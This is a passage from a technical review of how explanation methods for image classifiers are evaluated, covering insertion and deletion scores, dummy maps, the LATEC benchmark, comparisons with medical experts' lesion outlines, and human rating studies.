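| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

Neither formula uses pixel positions, so shuffling the pixels of a Grad-CAM map would turn its smooth blob into speckle without changing either score. The blob counts as complex because thousands of its pixels have some importance.

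In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 scores. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM ranked 12th of 14 methods for simplicity, while Guided Backpropagation ranked second. They call such results counter-intuitive, because Grad-CAM's maps look less noisy, and recommend either new measures or studies with people.

### Insertion and deletion

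To compute a deletion score, a program starts with the full photograph and replaces its pixels with a fill, from most to least important according to the map. After each step, it records the probability of the predicted class. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. For an insertion score, the program starts with the fill, often a blurred copy of the photograph, and restores the pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

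A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the dog example, the score rises by 0.6 if one or both ears are visible and by 0.1 if the tail is visible. The table uses the average score over the three steps as the area.

| Order of importance | Score as parts appear | Insertion | Score as parts disappear | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, ear, tail | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 0.27 |
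| Ear, tail, ear | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 |

A ranking scores better on insertion if the tail comes second, because the other ear adds nothing once one is visible. Deletion scores are better when both ears come first, because the classifier's score stays high until both are gone. No ranking is therefore best on both metrics, even if it is made by someone who knows exactly how the classifier works.

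### The energy pointing game

The ordinary pointing game checks only the highest value in a map, while the energy pointing game calculates the share of the map's positive importance that falls inside the annotated box. If the positive values add up to 10 and those inside the box add up to 7, the score is 0.7.

A map that spreads its weight evenly across the image gets a score equal to the fraction of the image inside the box. A score of 0.7 is therefore well above chance for a box that covers a tenth of the photograph, but no better than chance for one that covers 70%. Like any comparison with a box drawn by a person, the game measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

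### The shapes that each score favours

| Score | Favoured shape | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy and Gini index | A few bright pixels, scattered or together | Position has no effect |
| Deletion, pixel by pixel | Scattered pixels | Small holes everywhere quickly disrupt the classifier |
| Insertion, pixel by pixel | A smooth blob | It restores connected areas, which filters can respond to |
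| Removal of whole patches | Patches | The test changes the same units as the method |
| Energy pointing game | A compact mark well inside the object | Importance that spills out of the box lowers the score |

In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) tested the effect of shape directly by scoring eight methods on ImageNet photographs, then blurring the maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and scoring the blurred maps. The table shows results for ResNet-50. RISE averages many random masks.

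| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 91.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 86.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 81.7% |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 82.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 89.5% |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 89.0% |

Blurring a map adds no information about the classifier, but it removed more than three-quarters of the gap between SmoothGrad's and Grad-CAM's insertion scores. It also more than doubled Integrated Gradients' deletion score. As with stability, comparing a pixel-level method with a coarse one therefore partly means comparing their resolutions.

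Methods that use patches have a similar advantage when the test removes patches. In LATEC, a method that slides a plain square over the image ranked third of 17 on a score computed by replacing patches, but 16th on one computed by removing small groups of pixels. Klein and colleagues explain that the patch score works almost the same way as the method it evaluates.

### Dummy maps

One way to test a score is to apply it to maps that are certainly wrong. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 scores from Quantus to nine real methods and three dummies: random noise, the output of an edge detector, and a blurred spot at the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

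None of the dummies uses the classifier, so a reliable faithfulness score should rank all three near the bottom. None of the six faithfulness scores did so for every network and dataset. Two, one that removes pixels and one that removes patches, gave random noise a good rank on ResNet-50. Random noise scatters the holes, which probably damages every part of the photograph at once and makes the probability fall quickly. Another score ranked the centre spot first or last, depending on the dataset.

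These errors are more serious than a disagreement about Grad-CAM and SHAP, because nobody disputes where the dummies belong. A study that reports faithfulness scores should include at least one dummy of each shape, because random noise is a weak control for a smooth map.

Random noise also did well on the randomisation tests, as expected from the proof by Binder and colleagues. The centre spot ranked badly on simplicity because it spreads over much of the frame. A small disc surrounded by zeros would have done much better.

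Stassin and colleagues also looked for scores that duplicate each other. On ImageNet, entropy and the Gini index gave the same order for all 66 pairs of maps on VGG-16 and all but one on ResNet-50, so a paper that reports both is effectively reporting one result. The faithfulness scores agreed too little, as no two of them correlated significantly on every network and dataset.

### Agreement between scores

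*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) found that most scores rank methods inconsistently from image to image. It recommends running a pilot study for each use, with many scores and few images, instead of relying on a general benchmark.

Vandersmissen and Oramas found that explanations with better insertion scores tended to have worse deletion scores. For each method, they correlated the two scores across the photographs, after reversing deletion so that higher meant better for both. They found correlations between −0.64 and −0.72, and concluded that the two scores reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation.

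The photographs may explain much of this. If the classifier recognises a photograph easily, its probability stays high even with many pixels missing, which raises both curves. This improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score, regardless of which pixels the map marks. Subtracting the score of a random map on the same photograph would remove much of the effect.

Results for ROAD, a version of deletion that fills removed pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours to make the holes harder to detect, support this reading. In the comparison across photographs, its correlation with ordinary deletion was between 0.70 and 0.93. Klein and colleagues compared how the scores rank methods, and found a negative correlation between ROAD and the scores that remove or insert pixels step by step. Two scores can rank photographs similarly by difficulty but rank methods differently, and only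 the comparison of method rankings helps someone choose a method.

### LATEC

LATEC is the largest of these comparisons, with 7,560 combinations of method, score, network and dataset, and 50 examples for each. Its image data consists of ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and satellite pictures, and it also includes three-dimensional data. Of its 20 scores, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure simplicity. The robustness scores resemble the stability measures described earlier.

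The scores often conflicted. The ranks from different scores agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases for the sliding square, Score-CAM, DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the input, but in most cases for KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP.

Klein and colleagues summarise the results by ranking the methods on each score and averaging the ranks. The table shows some of the resulting positions among 14 methods for images and convolutional networks. A position of 1 is best, and a half indicates a tie.

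| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 1 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 8.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 11.5 | 6 | 10 |
| KernelSHAP | 13 | 13 | 13.5 |
| LIME | 14 | 14 | 6 |

LATEC recommends GradientSHAP as a starting point and advises against LIME and KernelSHAP for images. The advice against those two has little support, because LATEC ran them with only ten altered copies of each image. It divided the images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image has 196 squares. Ten copies cannot determine a coefficient for each of the 196 squares, and LIME's default is 1,000 copies. The benchmark shows that LIME performs poorly with too few copies, but not how it performs as most people use it.

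The average rank also hides the size of the gaps between methods. Several of the faithfulness scores are closely related, so any bias they share towards certain methods counts more than once. Averaging therefore reduces the influence of a single odd score but cannot remove a bias that many of the scores share.

*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) applies the scheme to medical scans and prefers methods that rank consistently high on both faithfulness and plausibility. This rule penalises a method for revealing that the network relies on a shortcut.

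### Images with a known answer

Another approach is to build images in which the location of the evidence is known in advance. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arrange four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes. Their main score, precision, is the share of positive importance that falls on the target photographs. This is an energy pointing game with the target photographs as the box, and they fill half the mosaic, so chance is 0.5. A map that always marks a disc at the centre also scores 0.5, because the disc covers an equal part of each photograph.

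They made three sets of mosaics:

- 200 with tabby cats and sports cars, which should be easy to tell apart
- 200 with Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look alike
- 10,000 covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes

Precision was highest for the cats and cars and much lower for the dogs. The dog maps may still be correct despite their low score. If both breeds have the same white chest, the network may detect evidence for "Bernese" in all four photographs, and a faithful map should then mark all four.

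Fresz and colleagues also measured how consistent the ranking of methods is across mosaics. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On ResNet50, the rankings were quite consistent, with an alpha of 0.88 for the cats and cars and 0.71 for ImageNet. On VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6.

For ImageNet, they recommend KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, but with reservations. Importance on the non-target photographs should be negative, and another of their scores, specificity, measures the share of it that is negative. Even the best method averaged below 0.6 on specificity with ResNet50, and no method did well on every score.

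Mosaics provide better evidence than a bounding box on an ordinary photograph, because the non-target photographs are as large and as central as the target ones. But Fresz and colleagues point out that a map whose only bright pixel falls on a target photograph would have perfect precision. A second score is needed to measure how much of the relevant evidence the map covers.

FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset from 2023, contains computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as beaks, wings and tails. A researcher can redraw a bird without its beak, measure how far the class score falls, and check whether the map gave the beak a matching importance. The new drawing has no grey hole where the beak was, which avoids the usual problem with fills. However, the test can only check importance part by part, and Vandersmissen and Oramas caution that synthetic images are usually much simpler than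 photographs. A method that works on drawn birds may still fail on a photograph of a bird half hidden by leaves.

### Training a method on the score

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, introduced Ra-NEM, a method that learns to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network on top of it:

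1. The second network uses the classifier's internal features to give each pixel an importance value.
2. The program picks a random number *k*, keeps roughly the *k* most important pixels and replaces the rest with a plain colour, a blur or noise.
3. Training adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for its original top class.

They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher scores are better. ViT is a transformer.

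| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |

Ra-NEM had the best score on three networks but ranked fifth on VGG16. Even training directly on the score does not guarantee the best possible map, so when a method wins a comparison, we learn little about how much better a map could be.

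A top score also means something narrower than "faithful", because Ra-NEM is trained to choose pixels that are enough for the prediction when everything else is missing. Møller and colleagues argue that insertion and deletion are equivalent if they use the same fill, but their formula for deletion removes the least important pixels first. Deletion usually removes the most important pixels first, and the example of the ears and the tail shows that different maps can then score best on insertion and deletion.

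The selected pixels may also give the classifier a clue that was not in the photograph. According to Vandersmissen and Oramas, ROAD was developed after the observation that the shape of the mask can itself reveal the class. In one example, Ra-NEM marks the shaft of a hammer and the outline of its head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. But an outline on a plain background also looks like a drawing of a hammer, so the classifier may be recognizing the shape of the mask. Keeping the mask and filling the selected pixels with an unrelated texture would show how much the classifier relies on the outline.

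Some results suggest that Ra-NEM has learned more than how to raise its scores. On ConvNeXt, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses a plain colour and a blur, almost the same as the full version's 0.468. On ResNet50, the predicted class changed after 16.8% of the image was removed in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24.2% for RISE. Ra-NEM's maps also had an average correlation of only 0.051 with those from randomised networks. But the removal test is closely related to the scores that Ra-NEM was built to improve, and a method trained on a score should do well on it even if the score is flawed. Tests with mosaics or synthetic birds would give more independent evidence.

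### The choice of fill, and choosing after seeing the results

The fill affects these scores as much as it affects LIME and SHAP. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random fill on ResNet-50. For a score that removes patches, the ranking of methods hardly changed with the fill, and correlations between rankings were above 0.85. For two other scores, including pixel-by-pixel deletion, some correlations were below 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 means that changing the fill reverses the order of two in every five pairs of methods.

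Møller and colleagues report that their ranking is stable across fills, but their own figures for ConvNeXt show an exception.

| Fill | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise for both curves | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Plain colour for both | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur for both | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Plain colour for deletion, blur for insertion | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |

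RISE beats Integrated Gradients with each fill on its own, but clearly loses to it with the mixture of fills used for the main results. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE also shrinks from 0.199 with a plain colour fill to 0.063 with a blur.

This freedom lets a researcher choose which method wins, deliberately or not. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods using a version of the deletion score in which lower is better. They considered 18 combinations of settings, all based on common practice: three fills, three numbers of pixels to remove per step, and maps with or without rescaling. On handwritten digits, changing only the fill moved layer-wise relevance propagation from last place to first.

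| Method | Noise fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

On small chest X-rays, any of the three methods could win under a suitable setting. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the plain gradient won every comparison shown, and the paper concludes that there is less room for manipulation there. But the plain gradient had the worst average rank on ImageNet over all 18 settings, so it must have lost under many of them. The paper's search compared differences in raw scores rather than ranks, and probably missed settings that would have changed the winner.

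Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to select a favourable result, but it takes 18 times as much computation here, and someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. A safeguard that needs less computation is to fix the scores, fills and step sizes before computing any results, and to publish the results for every setting tried.

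## Comparisons with experts' outlines in medical images

In many medical datasets, an expert has outlined the part of the image that justifies the diagnosis. Researchers use these outlines to score explanation methods in three steps:

1. A radiologist or pathologist draws around the lesion.
2. Software marks every pixel of the attribution map above a threshold. Many studies use Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates a map's high values from its low ones.
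3. The score is the overlap between the marked region and the outline, measured by IoU or by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

For a single pair of regions, Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.67. Some studies also report a hit rate, which is the same measure as the pointing game.

### Chest X-rays

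An overlap of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing how much two experts' outlines overlap. For *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) therefore had two radiologists draw the reference outlines and a separate group of radiologists outline the same X-rays. The overlap between the two sets shows how well human experts do the same task.

The study tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion on ten findings from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. It combined 30 networks for each architecture. Its main results cover only X-rays where the networks correctly detected the finding, so wrong predictions did not count against the explanation methods.

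All seven methods did worse than the radiologists overall. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 was generally the best combination, and the table compares it with the radiologists.

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Largest gap (lung lesions) | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Findings with a significantly lower score | 5 | 7 |
| Findings with a significantly higher score | 2 | 0 |
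| Findings with no significant difference | 3 | 3 |

With wrong predictions included, Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU than the radiologists for seven findings instead of five.

The 24.0% comes from the version published in 2022; the preprint gives 26.6%. The two versions also differ on consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists there by 56.1% according to the preprint and by 128.1% according to the published paper. Both figures are consistent with Grad-CAM scoring about 2.3 times as high as the radiologists, if the difference is divided by Grad-CAM's score in the preprint and by the radiologists' score in the published paper. Since IoU cannot exceed 1, the radiologists' IoU must have been below 0.44. Grad-CAM's lead on consolidation therefore reflects experts' poor agreement on the edges of a hazy patch as much as Grad-CAM's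 own performance.

Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times on the same X-ray. For example, the networks detected support devices, such as tubes and wires, very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU for them was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. A coarse grid can explain the low IoU by itself, but it cannot explain the low hit rate so easily. If a tube 5 pixels wide runs straight through a row of cells 32 pixels wide, it fills about a sixth of them, so even a perfect choice of cells would have an IoU of about 0.16.

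Overlap with the experts' outlines was better when the networks were more confident. It was worse for every finding when Saporta and colleagues used the best single network instead of the 30 combined, so a hospital that runs one network should expect lower scores than the combined networks achieved.

### Lymph nodes

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. It uses patches of 96 by 96 pixels from PatchCamelyon, a public set of microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Three networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB3) predict whether a patch contains tumour, and 2,847 of the tumour patches have outlines by pathologists and trained students.

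LIME appears in two versions, each using 10,000 altered copies of an image with the hidden regions filled in black. LIME AVG averages the maps from three superpixel algorithms. Squaregrid LIME replaces the superpixels with seven regular grids of 9 to 576 squares and adds up the resulting maps. SHAP here means DeepSHAP, with 200 tumour-free patches as references.

| Method | IoU, VGG19 | IoU, ResNet50 | IoU, EfficientNetB3 | Seconds per image |
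|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| LIME AVG | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 14.2 |
| Squaregrid LIME | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The order is the same on all three networks, and on EfficientNetB3 it also held at two fixed thresholds, 0.3 and 0.7. One method can still mark a larger area than another at a fixed threshold, so these results don't rule out an effect of area size on the order.

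A different method ranked first on faithfulness. The first column of the next table shows the average drop in predicted probability as the most important pixels are replaced with the image's mean value.

| Method | Average drop (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| LIME AVG | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
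| Squaregrid LIME | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.32 |

The average drop and the deletion score are nearly the same measurement, since one averages the probability lost and the other averages the probability that remains. SHAP's lead on both is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a lead on one.

### Do the mechanisms explain the ranking?

Costa da Silva attributes Grad-CAM's low overlap to the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer. In a ResNet50, this grid is normally only 3 by 3 cells for a 96-pixel image, unless the software enlarges the image first. But Grad-CAM++ uses the same layer, so resolution cannot explain the gap of 0.14 between the two methods on EfficientNetB3.

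The other proposed reason, that Grad-CAM++ weights individual positions and so picks out several small areas of tumour, probably doesn't apply to the ResNet50. If the network's score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages, as the description of the networks suggests, the slope is the same in every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM++ gives every position in that map the same weight. The two methods then differ only in how much weight they give each whole feature map, and Grad-CAM++ drops the maps that lower the tumour score. That could change the size or position of the marked region, but the study doesn't report how large the regions were.

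DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values, and a single ReLU is enough to make it wrong, which weakens the explanation that SHAP scores well because Shapley values guarantee faithfulness. Pixel-by-pixel deletion also favours scattered pixels like those in DeepSHAP's speckled maps. Its lead on insertion is better evidence, because insertion usually favours smooth maps, but it beats Grad-CAM++ by only 0.02.

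Costa da Silva says that LIME does badly on patches that are tumour throughout. This fits how LIME works, because hiding part of the tumour leaves plenty of it visible, so the classifier's score hardly falls. Costa da Silva goes too far in exempting gradient methods from this problem, since gradients can also vanish when a network has more evidence than it needs.

The difference between the two LIME versions more likely comes from the seven maps not counting equally than from the grids' lower resolution, which is the paper's explanation, since the finest grid has squares of only 4 by 4 pixels. Evidence that gives one large coefficient in a large square is split into many small coefficients on a finer grid, so the coarse grids, with squares up to 32 pixels wide, probably dominate the sum. The timings are also puzzling, because squaregrid LIME was almost four times as fast, although seven grids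 should need more classifier runs than three sets of superpixels if each gets 10,000 copies.

### How much the lymph-node scores can support

A bigger problem is that the labels and outlines cover different areas. A PatchCamelyon label depends only on whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour, whereas the outlines include tumour anywhere in the patch. A network that had learned the labelling rule perfectly would ignore everything outside the central square. On a patch full of tumour, a faithful map of that network would mark only the central ninth and have an IoU of 0.11, while a map that marked the whole patch would have an IoU of 1.

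A control that marks the whole patch would have been useful. Its IoU would equal the share of the patch that tumour covers, which could easily exceed 0.52 on average. Without that figure, even the best score in the study is hard to interpret.

The statistics are inconsistent too. On EfficientNetB3, Grad-CAM++ did significantly better than Grad-CAM and squaregrid LIME, but not LIME AVG (*p* = 0.09) or SHAP (*p* = 0.12). The paper also reports narrow confidence intervals that don't overlap, and describes the two results as consistent. With 2,847 patches, the difference of 0.06 between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP would be about 14 standard errors, which is very hard to reconcile with a *p* of 0.12. The intervals are probably too narrow, because many patches come from the same slides and aren't independent. The top three methods are best treated as roughly equal.

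Costa da Silva also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's AUC and the overlap of its maps, and infers that better classifiers give better explanations. Spearman's correlation calculated from the published averages is about 0.50. The data also include only three networks, so they can't establish a general link. The averages rise with AUC for every method, but three networks would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

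### Brain tumours

*A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification* (Alelyani, Alamri and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanation methods on a network that classifies brain scans as one of three tumour types or "no tumour". A second network first removes noise from each scan. The classifier was 98.93% accurate. The comparison covers 24 maps from each method.

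| Method | Focus ratio | Drop in score on deletion | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.678 | 0.550 | 0.088 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.581 | 0.081 |
| SHAP | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.065 |

Alelyani and colleagues prefer Grad-CAM and describe its regions as compact and "clinically interpretable". They take its focus ratio as evidence that it concentrates on clinically relevant tumour regions, but the paper never defines this ratio and mentions no tumour outlines. The public dataset supplies a class label for each scan, which doesn't show where the tumour is.

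As published, the focus ratio of 0.678 is weak evidence that Grad-CAM finds tumours. If the ratio measures how much of a map's importance lies close together, a smooth blob will score well wherever it falls, and a disc in the middle of every scan would score even higher. If it measures importance inside the tumour, the paper would need to report who marked the tumours and how.

The phrase "clinically interpretable" is therefore based on the researchers' own impression of the maps. Several of them work in radiology departments, so their impression has some value, but they knew which method had produced each map. They also acknowledge that the study includes no comparison with expert radiologists.

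The deletion scores don't show that Grad-CAM is better. LIME's average is higher by 0.031, but with only 24 maps and no reported measure of spread, we can't tell whether that difference is real. All three methods may be equally good at finding pixels that affect the prediction.

### Evidence outside the outline

Scoring explanations against experts' outlines makes sense only if the classifier uses the tissue inside the outlines. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes chest X-ray networks that relied on other parts of the image. One detected pneumonia partly from the small "L" and "R" markers that show the patient's left and right. Others detected COVID-19 from the same markers or from bright areas at the edge of the image.

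A faithful map for such a network would mark the letter and score badly against the experts' outlines, as with the dog classifier that relied on grass. Wienholt and colleagues conclude that a method that outlines the disease correctly still explains the network poorly if the network based its decision on something else.

Overlap can also be low when a classifier has learned something medically sensible. A radiologist outlines the whole of an enlarged heart, but a classifier can estimate its size from the edge. If the heart were a disc and a faithful map marked only the outer tenth of its radius, the IoU would be 0.19.

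MedicalPatchNet is a classifier rather than a post-hoc method. It cuts each X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. Its map consists of the squares' scores, so it shows exactly how much each square contributed. Wienholt and colleagues tested it on the outlines published by Saporta and colleagues. The average hit rate was 0.485, so the map's highest point missed the outline about half the time. Some of the misses may come from the size of the squares, since the centre of a square can lie outside a small lesion that the square contains. Because the map is faithful by design, the result still shows that a low hit rate doesn't prove a method unfaithful.

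Grad-CAM's hit rate in the same study was 0.376, but it was applied to an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S, which classified about equally well. The gap of 0.109 could mean that Grad-CAM misrepresents the network, or that the ordinary network relies more on areas outside the lesions. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about their own results.

A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by covering the outlined lesion with realistic healthy tissue and running the classifier again. If the score stays high, the rest of the image is enough to produce it, so a map that marks only the lesion is incomplete at best.

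### Usefulness to a clinician

Despite this objection, outlines are a fair test of the network and the explanation method together, which is how Saporta and colleagues present their comparison with radiologists. A radiologist who uses a heatmap to find a lesion needs the heatmap to mark the right place. A bright patch over healthy lung wastes time whether the network or the explanation method is at fault.

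*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* gives some support to this view. Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines of the lesions, far higher than in the studies of X-rays and lymph nodes. Three radiologists read 912 images first without the heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time.

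The design exaggerates the benefit, though, because the readers always saw the heatmaps second. Anyone reading an image a second time is likely to be faster and may notice something new. A bright spot can also reveal that the classifier predicted cancer, which could help a radiologist even if the spot is in the wrong place. Half of the readers should have seen the heatmaps first, and a control group should have seen the prediction without a map.

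The reply also covers only one use of a heatmap. A clinician may want the map as a warning that the classifier is wrong, and high overlap can then be harmful, because a method that always marked the lesion would make a prediction based on the "L" marker look trustworthy. Costa da Silva scored only correct detections, so the lymph-node results don't show what the maps look like when the classifier misses a lesion or finds one that isn't there. The main results of Saporta and colleagues have the same limitation.

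### What most medical studies do with their maps

Most studies that apply these methods don't measure overlap. In *Explainable AI in healthcare*, Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies from 2020 to 2025, ten of them on medical imaging. They cite nine of the ten as examples of studies that judge explanations only by how plausible the maps look or by informal comments from clinicians, without systematic tests of faithfulness or stability. They mention no such test for the tenth either.

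One of the nine studies applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to a classifier trained on 12,446 kidney scans, but reported numbers only for the classifier, not for the explanations. None of the 36 studies tested its classifier on data from an outside source, so a shortcut specific to one hospital could easily have gone unnoticed.

Ten studies are a small sample, and the search was narrow. Aravindkumar and colleagues screened only the first 20 Google Scholar results for each query, and one of their imaging queries excluded papers that mention detection or diagnosis. The nine-in-ten proportion is therefore a rough estimate, but it would be very unlikely if such tests were routine in the field.

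Researchers who measure overlap may still trust the pictures more than the measurement. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* shows Grad-CAM maps for a lung cancer and a breast cancer, and describes a "close alignment" with the signs that pathologists look for. But the average IoU with the experts' outlines was 0.08. Two regions of equal size with that IoU share about 15% of their area.

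## People's ratings of the maps

Rating studies are a more systematic way to judge maps by eye, as a researcher does when describing a heatmap as closely aligned with a tumour. Participants see an image, the classifier's prediction and one or more maps, and answer fixed questions about them. This is the most direct way to learn whether people find a map readable, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded, how the map is drawn and who the participants are.

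### How a rating study works

The usual format is a Likert scale, a statement with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps on two such statements: "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A clear map of a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass around them should get a 5 on the first statement, which is about the map, and a 1 on the second, which is about the classifier. Averaging the two scores hides this difference.

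People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Rankings avoid this problem. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 participants saw four explanations of each image side by side and ranked them by helpfulness. But a ranking doesn't show how much the maps differ in helpfulness, and even the top-ranked map may be useless.

*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had participants mark the parts of a painting that they considered relevant to a label such as "convex mirror" before ranking seven maps. This added step lets researchers check how closely the rankings follow participants' own marks.

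The order of the maps affects ratings because raters improve with practice and then get tired. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) gave every participant a tutorial and then five heatmaps from each of four methods, in random order. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* points out that many studies test only one method. An average rating of 3.5 for a single method is hard to interpret, since people might give 3.5 to any coloured overlay.

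### The PASTA dataset

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) presents PASTA, by far the largest collection of ratings. It uses 1,000 images of indoor scenes, everyday objects, pets, cars and monuments. Of its 20 explanation methods, 14 produce maps and six produce weighted lists of concepts such as "wheel" or "muzzle". Most methods ran on several networks, which made 46 combinations of method and network, and people rated about 21 of these for each image. Five people answered six questions about each of 21,100 explanations, giving 633,000 ratings.

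1. Does the explanation match how you would explain the predicted class?
2. Can it be trusted?
3. Is it easy to understand?
4. Could many people understand it, whatever their age, country or culture?
5. How much did it change after a light alteration of the image that left the prediction in place?
6. How much did it change after a strong alteration that changed the prediction?

A low score is good on the fifth question and a high score is good on the sixth.

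The 24 annotators were all based in India and aged 19 to 37. They were trained in deep learning and explanation methods, and had weekly meetings to clear up confusion. Training prevents misunderstandings, but it also makes the raters less like the untrained people who may later use the maps. The workload was also heavy, at about 4,400 explanations per person going by the totals, although the paper gives the figure as 147.

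Across all explanations, raters gave an average of 3.46 for ease of understanding but only 2.83 for how well the explanation matched their own. The table shows the average ratings of maps for ResNet50. Most of the methods are variants of Grad-CAM. FullGrad adds up gradients from the input and the intermediate layers.

| Method | Matches own explanation | Easy to understand | Change, same prediction | Change, new prediction |
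|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 3.86 | 1.98 | 4.03 |
| Deep Feature Factorization | 3.41 | 3.86 | 2.22 | 4.18 |
| Score-CAM | 3.32 | 3.73 | 2.32 | 4.50 |
| HiResCAM | 3.28 | 3.72 | 2.21 | 4.60 |
| XGrad-CAM | 3.26 | 3.71 | 2.10 | 4.63 |
| Element-wise Grad-CAM | 3.23 | 3.69 | 2.19 | 4.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 3.67 | 2.22 | 4.65 |
| Eigen-CAM | 3.12 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 4.25 |
| EigenGrad-CAM | 3.09 | 3.61 | 2.13 | 4.32 |
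| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.64 | 4.70 |
| Ablation-CAM | 2.71 | 3.46 | 3.07 | 4.17 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.21 | 3.78 | 4.51 |
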